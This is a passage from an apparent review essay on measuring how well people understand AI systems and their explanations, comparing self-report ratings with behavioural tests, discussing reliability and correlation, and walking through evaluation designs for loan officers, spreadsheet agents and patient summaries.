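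Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5, a newer model than the one Levy and colleagues used, present its solutions in six formats. They inserted a single error into some of the solutions, and 50 people tried to find it. Checking the answers was simple because the researchers knew which step they had changed. The table shows four of the formats.

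| Format | Preferred overall | Inserted errors located | False alarms | Rated ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them check solutions. The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The most popular format got 13 votes and the plain text got 11. The plain text also had the best ease ratings and the best test results, so ease ratings matched performance in this study but stated preferences did not. Each person judged only one solution per format in the error task, so false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two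 people and five. The gap between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of the errors is more convincing.

Finding an inserted error shows that someone can check the maths, which is different from knowing how the model produced it. Lim and colleagues also asked people which step led most directly to the answer, but measured only how much people agreed with one another, because they found it hard to define which dependencies were correct. Agreement cannot replace an answer key. In Levy and colleagues' test, most of the majority answers were wrong.

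### Checking an agent's spreadsheet edits

An AI agent that edits a spreadsheet changes cells and formulas that the user is then responsible for. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called PISTA that pauses after each major step. It shows the formula it used, explains what it did and why, and lets the user ask questions, correct the step or try an alternative. They compared it with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

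Sixteen people, twelve graduate students and four financial analysts, used both agents on two tasks of similar difficulty. The order varied between participants. One task was to calculate a final price for each order from the items in it. The other was to multiply revenues by probabilities from another sheet, add up the results by priority, and remove duplicates that differed only in capitalization. Each task had five requirements.

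The researchers measured understanding in three ways. After each task, they asked people to explain what the agent had done and why. Raters then counted how often each explanation did one of five things:

- mentioned a step or result
- said why a change happened
- named a formula or piece of logic
- said where the agent went wrong
- identified a particular column, cell or value.

People also filled in a rating questionnaire. The researchers logged people's activity, including the prompts they typed, and counted the problems found and the requirements met.

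| Measure | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Points counted per explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of a prompt | 13 words | 28 words |
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The explanations were significantly more detailed with PISTA (p = 0.015). People also rated it significantly better for seeing what had changed, identifying changes to formulas and guiding the agent. Their prompts were shorter, as expected given that they could correct a single step without describing the whole task again. They also needed fewer prompts than with the ordinary agent, which averaged 4.00, but the paper gives the average for PISTA as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

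The finished spreadsheets were hardly any better, and people met only about half of the requirements with either agent. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a real benefit or harm of one requirement in five. The number of problems found is also hard to interpret, because it includes some that PISTA pointed out and nobody knew how many there were. Inserting known errors, as Lim and colleagues did, would have shown what share people caught.

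Participants said they trusted PISTA more because they could inspect each step. One said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in each step helps people trust an agent to the right degree. To test this, they would have to compare each person's trust with the accuracy of that person's spreadsheet. The agent leaves half the requirements unmet, so without that comparison, participants' growing trust could equally be misplaced.

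### Whether a detailed explanation is correct

Coded explanations are a behavioural measure that can reveal what a multiple-choice test misses, such as a mistake no researcher thought to include among the options. Comparing the same person's explanations of two agents prevents talkative people from distorting the result.

But the score counts what people mention, and Sabouri and colleagues don't describe checking whether it was true. Suppose the agent multiplies revenues by the wrong column of probabilities. Hana explains that it looked up each probability on the second sheet, multiplied it by the revenue in column F and added up the results by priority. She names steps, a formula and a column, so she scores several points, but she has missed the error. Ivo says only that the probabilities are wrong. He might score one point, although he has noticed what matters most. In the real study, people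 who used the ordinary agent mainly talked about errors, so their shorter explanations may not have been worse.

PISTA also made parroting easier by showing people the formula and the reason for each step. The higher score shows that people remembered more of what the agent had done, which is useful, but not that they could spot a bad formula or predict what a good one would do.

Researchers could fix part of this by marking each point as right or wrong against the spreadsheet's formulas. They could also use a much simpler intervention than deleting sentences from a reasoning text. For example, they could ask what would happen to the total if the probability of one sale fell from 80% to 60%, then change that cell and let the spreadsheet recalculate. The result would not depend on a second model's judgement, and nobody could predict it correctly just by repeating PISTA's description.

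## What self-report measures well: AI literacy and perceived predictability

In most experiments on explanations, people rate their understanding of a system they met only minutes earlier. They have had much longer to judge their **AI literacy**, their general ability to understand, use and evaluate AI. If self-ratings match test scores anywhere, AI literacy is a likely place. Researchers also rely heavily on self-report to measure it. Of the 16 AI literacy scales that Tomáš Lintner found in a 2024 review, 13 were self-report.

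### Teachers' ratings and test scores

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave both kinds of measure to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" and answered multiple-choice questions about using AI in teaching. In one question, they had to choose the task best suited to a high "temperature" setting, which makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correct choice was brainstorming new character designs for a video game.

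After dropping weak items, the researchers had 13 self-rating statements on four topics and 18 test questions on three topics. The table shows how the ratings for each topic correlated with the test scores.

| Self-rating | Test of concepts | Test of judging what AI can do | Test of practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Use | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evaluation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
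| Ethics | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

With 288 people, any correlation above about 0.12 is statistically significant, and seven of the twelve are higher than that. Zhang and colleagues' statement at one point that the two measures are not correlated is therefore too strong. But the ratings give little information about which areas a teacher is strong in. All four ratings correlated best with the test of concepts, and ratings for ethics correlated least with the test that covered ethical use.

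Some of the mismatch comes from the content of the statements. One ethics statement was "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology", which describes an attitude. A teacher can truthfully agree with it and still get the ethics questions wrong, because those questions test knowledge.

### Who overrates and who underrates themselves

Zhang and colleagues also statistically sorted the teachers into six groups by their self-ratings and scores. One group of 43 (15%) rated themselves high but had lower scores, and another of 59 (20%) rated themselves low but scored near the average. A third group of 47 rated themselves only average but had strong scores. Ratings and scores roughly agreed in the other three groups, which contained 139 teachers.

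These descriptions are relative, because the method compared each teacher's ratings and scores with the sample averages. If every teacher had overrated themselves by the same amount, the method would have shown no overrating. Because the correlations were weak, groups of overraters and underraters were also bound to appear.

Zhang and colleagues then analysed teachers separately by whether they had studied AI literacy before. Of the 186 who had, 75 mildly overrated themselves and 38 underrated themselves. Among the 102 who had not, no group clearly overrated itself, and 30 teachers rated themselves low and scored low. Yet in their discussion, Zhang and colleagues describe overrating as milder among the experienced teachers than the inexperienced ones, and link earlier study with more balanced self-assessment. The results fit the opposite view better, that a course can raise confidence more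 than knowledge, but they cannot establish either view because the teachers were not randomly assigned to courses.

### The pooled correlation

In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring how competently people use generative AI. Three of the studies correlated people's total scores on a self-rating questionnaire and a knowledge test. The correlations were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156. At 0.055, about 52 of every 100 people who rate themselves in the top half would also score in the top half, rising to 55 at the upper end of the interval.

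Verí warns against treating this as a general result. All three studies came from one research programme, surveyed German-speaking adults and used versions of the same questionnaire. The largest accounts for 77% of the pooled estimate, and its published p-value does not fit its correlation and sample size. Adding the average correlation from the Taiwanese teachers raises the estimate only to 0.079 (−0.025 to 0.181).

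Scores on the knowledge tests in the two larger studies correlated with scores on another knowledge test (0.58 and 0.59), so the tests measured something consistent. In a separate study, a test of generative AI literacy was a better predictor of people's performance on tasks with AI than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT.

Verí recommends self-ratings for finding out how confident people are, what training they may need and whether they feel they have improved, but would not use them to decide who is proficient. Ratings are also useful alongside a test, because a confident employee with a low score may need different training from one who knows the material but lacks confidence.

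Questions about habits may work better than questions about ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on how critically people use AI, including whether they verify its output. People with higher scores used more ways of checking claims and, in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool, judged more accurately whether claims were true. People may find it easier to remember whether they usually check an answer than to estimate how much they know.

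### Building a scale of perceived predictability

Sometimes a researcher wants to know what impression users have of a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system seems to its users. They first asked 20 online workers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned being able to predict it. Another 20 described what it means to feel able to predict an AI.

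The answers suggested three aspects of perceived predictability: whether people have seen enough of the system, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they can tell overall what it will do. The first two differ because more experience cannot make an inconsistent system predictable, just as someone who has watched a thousand rolls of a fair die still cannot predict the next one.

The researchers wrote 60 statements and reduced them to six:

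1. Six experts rated each statement for relevance and clarity, which left 40 after cuts and one addition.
2. Twenty online workers used the statements to rate a made-up system, put each statement in their own words and explained their answers. This exposed unclear wording and left 16.
3. Five more workers did the same with the revised statements, which left 12.
4. Two hundred people rated these 12, and the researchers kept the six that worked best without repeating one another.

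The second step also revealed a problem with the rating scale. Some people who described a neutral opinion had marked 5 out of 7, although the midpoint was 4, so the researchers gave each of the seven points a verbal label. Many XAI studies use rating questions that nobody has checked in this way, so some of their poor results may reflect badly made questionnaires rather than a weakness of self-report in general.

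The final questionnaire includes "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". A person's score is the average of the six ratings.

### Does the scale measure what it should?

The 200 people in the last step each saw one of five versions of a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the program was. These differences accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, and ratings differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of versions. People's impressions therefore responded to how predictable the program was.

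The six statements had a reliability of 0.96. However, scores for the three aspects correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.90, which is about the maximum possible given their reliabilities. In this experiment, the questionnaire measured one general impression rather than three separate ones.

In a second study, Schuff and colleagues had another 200 people use a program that classed restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It handled negation badly, classing "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants studied 20 examples, half of which the program had classified wrongly, then predicted its output for new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. Some also saw a heatmap or bar chart of how much each word mattered. Two groups of 25 used versions with random noise added to the word scores.

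People's ratings of how predictable the program was had almost no correlation (0.05) with the accuracy of their predictions. People rated the program as more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, although both showed the same information and accuracy did not differ significantly. Noise made predictions less accurate but did not significantly change the ratings.

The finding about noise is less certain than the others because the noisy groups were small and the analysis controlled for another rating scale that correlated at 0.86 with perceived predictability. If noise lowered both ratings, controlling for that scale could have hidden the effect on perceived predictability.

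Schuff and colleagues suggest that people felt able to predict the program because they could judge the sentences themselves. They could not do this with the coloured shapes, so they had to consider what they had learned about the program. If so, feeling able to predict a system is most likely to be misleading when people already have their own ideas about the right answer, as professionals usually do.

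Schuff and colleagues also report that perceived predictability did predict accuracy in a model that allowed for curved relationships and included people's other ratings. In the same model, people who trusted the program more made worse predictions, possibly because the program got half of the examples wrong, so someone who understood it had good reason to distrust it. A person who found it predictable but untrustworthy may have understood it best. This pattern would be useful if other studies found it too, but it does not make the predictability rating informative on its own.

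### When asking is the direct measure

Someone who predicts a program badly may still feel that it is predictable, so the weak correlation with accuracy does not show that people misreported their impressions. Self-report measures an impression directly, because people can say how a system seems to them, whereas researchers who watch their behaviour have to infer it.

The table shows how this might work for a nurse using a patient monitor.

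| What the hospital wants to know | Direct: ask the nurse | Indirect: watch what she does | Another reason for that behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the display seem clear? | She rates its clarity | She reads it quickly | She has used it for years |
| Is she confident in her reading? | She says how sure she is | She acts without a second look | She is in a hurry |
| Does she find it acceptable? | She says whether she wants it on the ward | She keeps using it | The ward has no other monitor |
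| Does she feel in control of the alarms? | She rates her sense of control | She often changes the settings | The default settings are poor |

Impressions can matter even when they are wrong about performance. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from classes with active exercises than from lectures, but felt they had learned less. A university that looked only at test scores would choose the active classes but not know why students might resist them. If it also asked students how much they felt they had learned, it could warn them that learning may feel harder when it is going well.

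People may answer even a direct question poorly because they are polite or careless, or because they misread the scale, as some of the online workers did. Researchers can reduce these errors in reporting an impression by testing the questions. But even a well-worded question about how predictable a program seems doesn't measure how well someone can predict it.

### How unreliable tests weaken correlations

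Defenders of self-report also question the evidence against it. As with SART and SAGAT, a weak correlation may partly reflect an unreliable test. Written out, the formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the test)

Suppose bank clerks rate how well they understand a loan program and take a quiz on it, and the true correlation between their perceived and actual understanding is 0.6. The rating has a reliability of 0.8, but the quiz is short and has a reliability of only 0.4. The expected observed correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.34. Of 100 clerks with above-average ratings, about 61 would score above average on the quiz, compared with 70 if both measures were perfectly reliable. With these measures, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.57.

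Low reliability is common in laboratory tasks. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students seven well-known psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people name a word's ink colour and are slower when the word names a different colour. The slowdown had a reliability of 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. For a similar task with arrows, the figures were 0.40 and 0.57, and for some measures reliability was close to zero. The same students also filled in a questionnaire on impulsiveness, and its five scales had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

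The Stroop effect is nonetheless one of the most dependable findings in psychology. The explanation lies in the definition of reliability:

reliability = real differences between people ÷ (real differences between people + measurement error)

Both quantities are variances, or squared standard deviations. If people's true slowdowns have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and the error has one of 20, the reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2. In a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the same task with the same error would have a reliability of 0.8. Experimenters favour tasks that affect everyone similarly, and such tasks rank individuals poorly. In the curve-sorting experiment, the accuracy scores likewise became unreliable once nearly everyone was guessing.

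Correcting for unreliability can change a conclusion. Hedge and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.52 between two tests of how well people hold back a response, and the correction raised it to 0.90. They present corrected values as illustrations, because the reliabilities are estimates. Researchers can also redesign the tasks to be more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox* (2023) describes versions that ranked people reliably in under 100 trials each.

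Many tests in evaluations of AI systems count right answers instead of subtracting one response time from another, so they may be more reliable than the laboratory tasks. Researchers still have to check each test's reliability, but few of the XAI experiments report such a check.

### Different questions, different answers

*Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) reports that self-report and behavioural measures of self-control, empathy, creativity and other traits typically correlate at between 0 and 0.20. Unreliability is only half of the paper's explanation. Some of the behavioural measures are reliable and still correlate weakly with self-report, and correcting for unreliability does not always strengthen the correlation. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar conclusion about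 self-control.

The two methods also measure different things. A task shows what people do in one unusual situation when they are trying their best, while a questionnaire records how they say they usually behave. In research cited by Dang and colleagues, manipulative, callous and narcissistic traits were unrelated to performance on reliable tests of empathy but strongly related to low self-reported empathy, which suggests that people with these traits can empathise but tend not to.

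There may be a similar gap in how people use AI systems. A clerk who knows she is being tested may study every explanation and predict the program's behaviour well, then ignore the explanations at work. Asking her how often she reads them at work could reveal what the test missed, though a log of what she opens would be a useful check on her answer.

In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires predicted real outcomes for students in low-income French schools better than a behavioural task did. But the best predictor was a questionnaire that teachers filled in about their students, so the result supports ratings in general more than self-report.

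### Response times as a measure of feelings

Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that asking people is usually better than using **implicit measures**, which infer thoughts and feelings from performance on quick tasks. In the Implicit Association Test, for example, people sort words or pictures into categories, and researchers take faster responses to some pairings as a sign of an attitude. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*, Corneille and Gawronski consider self-reports more reliable, more flexible and better at predicting behaviour. They also point out that people can predict their own implicit scores fairly well, so these scores do not simply reveal attitudes people are unaware of.

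In *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (2017), Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues measured the same people more than once and found an average correlation over time of 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for the corresponding self-reports. Stability is an advantage only when the thing being measured is stable. People's impression of how predictable a program is should change as they gain experience with it, so a lower correlation over time could be a good sign.

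In a 2025 reply to a critic, Corneille and Gawronski explain that they did not mean this defence to cover all performance tasks or all instruments that time responses. SPAM's questions, for example, have right answers, whereas an implicit measure of whether controllers like their display has none, so asking the controllers is probably better.

### How far the defence reaches

A reliable questionnaire can still be wrong. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025), people's ratings of how well they keep track of their own thinking had a reliability of 0.86, but people who rated themselves higher were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a reasoning test. People need a similar skill to rate their own understanding of a system.

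Unreliability also explains little of the mismatch between self-ratings and test scores in AI literacy. The short test in the largest study that Verí pooled had a reliability of 0.71. If all the tests were that reliable and the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.70, correcting for unreliability would raise the pooled correlation from 0.055 to only 0.08, and the upper end of its interval to 0.22. The highest correlation among the Taiwanese teachers would rise from 0.24 to about 0.32, so self-ratings would still be a poor way to find out how much each person knows.

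The data on perceived predictability are less conclusive. A correlation of 0.05 among 200 people is consistent with anything from about −0.09 to 0.19. If the prediction test had a reliability of 0.4, correcting for measurement error would raise the upper limit to about 0.3. Schuff and colleagues report the reliability of their questionnaire but not of the prediction test, so the size of this correction is unknown.

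The formula applies to correlations, not to differences between groups. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) explains that measurement error makes both harder to detect, while real differences between people make it easier to rank individuals but harder to see a difference between group averages.

Suppose a better explanation raises everyone's rating by 0.3 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. In one group, some users habitually rate generously and others harshly, so their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 before measurement error. In another group, users rate much more alike, and that standard deviation is only 0.3.

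| | Varied raters | Similar raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the rating | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| People needed per group to detect the improvement 80% of the time | about 220 | about 60 |

The more reliable rating is worse at detecting the better explanation because much of what it consistently measures is how generously people rate. High reliability therefore doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire's scores will depend on what an explanation contains.

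An unreliable test also can't explain why people in the Social Security experiment were equally satisfied with empty and useful explanations, since that comparison involved only ratings. People may still have rated their satisfaction accurately.

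## How to choose a measure for a given evaluation

An evaluator who has to pick a measure can work through six steps:

1. Write down the claim that the evaluation has to support.
2. Name the ability or experience in that claim.
3. Check whether a defensible answer key exists.
4. Choose the task closest to real use that the budget allows.
5. Decide what ratings, response times or eye tracking would add.
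6. Fix in advance how to read a disagreement between measures.

The choice of measure depends largely on how the claim is worded. "Nurses understand the new monitor" is too vague to test. Testing "nurses notice a falling oxygen level sooner with the new monitor" requires measuring response times, and testing "nurses find the new monitor less tiring" requires asking nurses for ratings.

### From the claim to the ability

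Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divide evaluations by whether they target the explanation itself, the understanding it is meant to produce, or the wider goal that understanding is meant to serve, such as fair decisions. If researchers measure only the goal, they can't tell from a poor result whether people misread the explanation or understood it but didn't find it useful. A good result can also mislead, because an explanation may raise trust just by making an output look justified.

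The ability that matters also depends on what people want the explanation for. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 XAI experts and 32 online workers to rate how important 12 qualities of an explanation are for different uses. Ease of understanding tied for first for finding out what a system can do (4.24 out of 5), but for auditing a system it scored only 3.60, compared with 4.66 for faithfulness to how the system works. Researchers can use these ratings to decide what to test, but the ratings are opinions about what would help, not evidence of what works. Liao and colleagues also point out that forward simulation does not test whether an explanation conveys how uncertain the AI is. Researchers could measure this by asking people which of the AI's answers are doubtful.

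*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. In a talk there entitled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", Simone Stumpf complained mainly that many studies never involve people and that researchers name and measure the same technical qualities in different ways. Timo Speith said he had found nearly 250 proposed qualities in 160 publications. He urged researchers to specify whether they mean understanding the explanation, the output or the whole model.

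The seminar's examples show how easily a measure can fail to test the claim it is meant to support. The participants agreed that an auditor needs actual understanding of a system. But one group outlined a study for checking a hiring program's fairness in which people look at screens and then say how well they think the program does its job. Their answers would not show whether they could spot a program that penalised women.

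### Choosing the task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how closely they resemble real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Example for a loan program |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing their work, or part of it | Loan officers decide on applications |
| Human-grounded | Anyone, on a simplified task | Online workers predict the program's output |
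| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers count the rules in the explanation |

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" mainly advises matching the type of evaluation to the claim. A researcher who claims only that people read short rules faster than long ones can test online workers, but one who makes a claim about loan officers needs to test loan officers or use a task very close to their work. Counting rules instead of testing people makes sense once experiments with people have shown that fewer rules help.

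These levels describe the people and the task, not what the researchers measure. A loan officer who rates an explanation at her own desk is taking part in an application-grounded evaluation, but she has given only an opinion. An evaluator therefore also needs Speith and Langer's division.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, take a stricter view: an explanation is worth the improvement it allows in a decision. To measure this, a researcher has to specify the possible actions, the possible facts the decision-maker is unsure about, how likely each fact is, and a score for every combination of action and fact. The explanation's value to people is then:

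value = average score with the explanation − average score without it

A program usually computes its explanation from information the decision-maker already has, such as an applicant's file and the program's output. An ideal decision-maker, who makes perfect use of that information, would gain nothing from the explanation. Real people may gain, because it can draw their attention to something they overlooked. The ideal decision-maker's score is an upper limit on theirs, and researchers can estimate it before recruiting anyone. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends checking first that the information could improve the decision at all, then that it would add to people's own judgements, and only then running the experiment.

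Guo and colleagues applied these checks to two published studies. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, highlighting the words that had influenced an AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so the gain may have had little to do with which words the AI used. When people judged whether product reviews were favourable, no explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. Guo and colleagues calculated that almost none of these explanations added useful information to people's own judgements, so the result could have been predicted.

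The frameworks differ on what to check first. The Dagstuhl participants would confirm that an explanation is faithful to the program before testing it on people. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can be faithful without helping people, and can help them without being faithful. Both positions are reasonable, but for different claims. An auditor who reads an unfaithful explanation will learn something false about the system, but a loan officer may make better decisions with a rough explanation.

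A decision score also requires agreement on what counts as a good decision. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI adviser that tells a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the adviser explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol in protest. A score based on regret would count the explanation as harmful, even though she had reason to want that information. Hullman agreed that explanations can be valuable when the decision problem leaves out something that matters.

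Evaluators usually have to compromise between these ideals because of cost. The design that does best on a simplified task can differ from the one that does best on the real task, so evaluators who use a simplified task should limit their claims to it.

### Writing the questions

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a test for FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a program recommends jobs to different groups. The test had nine questions of three types. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers took it before and after using the dashboard for three tasks.

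| Type | Share of marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 16% | What does an impact ratio of 0.75 mean? |
| Simulation | 36% | If one fairness measure gets worse, what happens to the overall score? |
| Free answer | 48% | What does the 78% on this screen mean, and where does it come from? |

Verheyden and colleagues warn that multiple choice can overestimate understanding, because people may recognise an answer they could not produce, or just guess. In the first test, 70 participants had to choose the meaning of "impact ratio" from a list. The ratio is the rate at which the program suggests a job to one group, divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Forty participants chose correctly, but 16 of them scored zero when they had to explain the ratio in their own words, even though they could still see the list.

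Conversely, 11 of the 30 people who did not choose the correct option got full marks for their own explanation, a share not much lower than among those who chose correctly (18 of 40). This may be partly because the questions tested slightly different knowledge. People could get full marks for writing that the ratio compares a group with the most privileged one, and still misread the number 0.75. Relying on either question alone would have meant misjudging many people.

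An "I don't know" option reduces guessing but does not eliminate it. In the first test, four people wrote that they did not know what the impact ratio meant, but three of them had just picked one of the definitions.

Open-ended answers need a scoring guide. Verheyden and colleagues listed what earned marks, and on some questions they deducted half a mark for false statements, which stops people from scoring well by writing a lot. Two researchers separately scored a tenth of the answers and agreed fairly well (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of them then scored the rest.

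Participants should also not be able to answer the questions just by reading the screen. In one of the tasks, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group the program treated worst, but their test scores did not predict who would succeed. The dashboard displayed each group's score, so participants could answer without knowing what that score meant. That may be enough for someone who only has to flag a problem, but someone choosing between fairness measures needs to understand what the scores mean.

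Some questions should have no answer in the explanation, to catch people who read too much into it. In their online study of credit scores, Xuan and colleagues asked ten questions, and for six of them the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Someone who always chose that option would score 60%, but people who saw one kind of explanation without the chatbot averaged 49%. The total is therefore misleading, and researchers should score the two kinds of question separately. With the full chatbot, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 68% to 80%, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. The published totals imply that accuracy on the other six questions rose from about 37% to 73%.

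### Guessing, ceilings and sample size

On 20 two-option questions, 14 right answers are not quite enough to beat chance at the 5% level. A person needs 15, which a guesser would reach 2.1% of the time. The next table shows how test length affects the result.

| Two-option questions | Right answers needed | Guessers who pass | People who know enough to be right 75% of the time who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
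| 10 | 9 | 1% | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 62% |
| 40 | 26 | 4% | 95% |

A ten-question test fails most people who have learned something useful. Offering more options helps, since with four options per question, 9 right out of 20 is enough to beat chance. But a test with too few questions still lets guessers through. Verheyden and colleagues screened their human resources participants with five four-option questions and a pass mark of three, which about one guesser in ten would reach. These thresholds apply to one person at a time. If 100 people all guess on the 20-question test, a few will probably pass, so a few high scores in a large group are weak evidence that anyone understands the system.

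A test can also be too easy. If people average 95% with the old screen, a better one can raise the score by only five points. Verheyden and colleagues tried out their questions beforehand to avoid this. The median score was 40% before the tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement, but only 43% after them, which meant that most people had learned little.

The number of participants needed depends on how much scores vary. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. They assumed a standard deviation of 17 points, but it turned out to be 24 in the group with fully correct overlays and 18 in the next group. With that much variation, the smallest difference they could reliably detect between those groups was about 10 points. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed 53 people per group to detect a medium-sized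 difference among three groups. A small pilot gives a better estimate of the variation than a guess. An unreliable test requires even more people.

### Adding other measures

An extra measure is worth collecting if its result could change what the evaluator does next. Response times are useful when people have to act fast, or when nearly everyone gets the answers right. Eye tracking is most useful after a test reveals a failure and the designers need to find its source. Ratings are worth including when the claim is about an experience, or when overconfidence would be dangerous.

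Stumpf and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are in each answer, and analysing questions one by one instead of relying on the total score. Suppose two patients each get eight of ten questions about their medicines right. One is 50% sure of her two wrong answers and will probably phone the pharmacist, while the other is 95% sure of a wrong dose and will probably take it. The total score doesn't show this difference, and a single confidence rating at the end could easily miss it.

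Researchers should decide how to interpret the results before they see them. Baer and colleagues chose two extra errors in 20 as the smallest loss that would matter, and registered four possible conclusions in advance.

| | Data rule out a loss of two or more | Data do not rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores fell significantly** | Small but detectable loss | Meaningful loss |
| **Scores did not fall significantly** | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

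An evaluator who collects both behavioural test results and ratings can write down in advance what decision each combination of results will lead to. Otherwise it is tempting to emphasise whichever measure favours the new design.

### A loan officer using a risk score

Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a program's risk score and is considering adding the three facts that affected the score most. The bank claims that these reasons will help officers notice when a score is based on bad data, such as a monthly income entered as a yearly one. The evaluation should therefore measure how well officers spot such errors. Forward simulation would test the wrong ability, because officers can see the score and do not have to predict it.

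Repayment records would make a poor answer key because, as Stumpf and colleagues note, nobody finds out whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it. Even when the bank did lend, a default after a low-risk score may be bad luck rather than a mistake in the score. The bank should instead plant known errors in old files and check that each one changes the score substantially.

It can first estimate how much there is to gain, as Guo and colleagues suggest. If one file in 20 contains such an error and missing it costs $2,000 on average, catching them all would be worth $100 per file. If officers already catch 40% of the errors, the reasons can add at most $60 per file. If officers already catch 95%, the reasons can add at most $5, which might not cover the cost of the time spent reading them.

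Forty officers each handle 60 files: 20 with the score alone, 20 with the score and real reasons, and 20 with the score and empty reasons. Five files in each set contain an error. Officers can approve a file, refuse it or send it back for checking. The main measure is the share of faulty files they send back, reported alongside the same share for sound files. The study would produce 200 decisions on faulty files for each version, roughly enough to detect a rise from 40% to 54% in the share sent back if the decisions were independent. Errors are much more common in this sample than at work, so officers may be more alert than usual.

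The Dagstuhl participants designed a similar study of intensive care, in which nurses choose a patient before they see the AI's advice, so researchers can see who changes their mind. The bank should leave out the initial choice, because its officers normally see the score from the start, and deciding first might make them read the file more carefully.

The software records how long each decision takes, and officers say how sure they are of it. The bank adopts the reasons if officers catch more errors with them than with either the score alone or the empty reasons, without returning many more files that are sound. If officers like the reasons but catch no more errors, the bank may keep them as a convenience but cannot present them as a safeguard. If officers become more confident in decisions where they miss an error, the bank drops the reasons.

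### A patient reading an AI summary

A hospital wants to give patients an AI-written summary of their treatment when they go home. It claims that patients will know what to do at least as well as they would with a nurse's summary, and will be no more worried. The comparison with a nurse follows Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to use human explanations as a baseline. The hospital needs to test whether patients know what to do and ask them to rate how worried they are.

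Two clinicians who have seen neither summary separately write an answer key from the patient's record, then drop any question on which they disagree. They should not use the summary as the key, because if it fails to mention that the patient must stop taking an old tablet, a patient who understands every word will still take the tablet. The researchers therefore compare each answer with both the record and the summary. An answer that contradicts the summary suggests a reading problem, and one that matches the summary but not the record suggests a faulty summary.

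Patients answer ten questions in their own words, such as what they would do if the new tablet made them dizzy on the third day, because they won't have multiple-choice options at home. They can look at the summary while they answer, as they could at home. The researchers report the questions about medicines individually, because a patient who gets nine of the ten questions right could still take a double dose. They keep safety questions that nearly everyone gets right, but do not expect those questions to show a difference between the two summaries.

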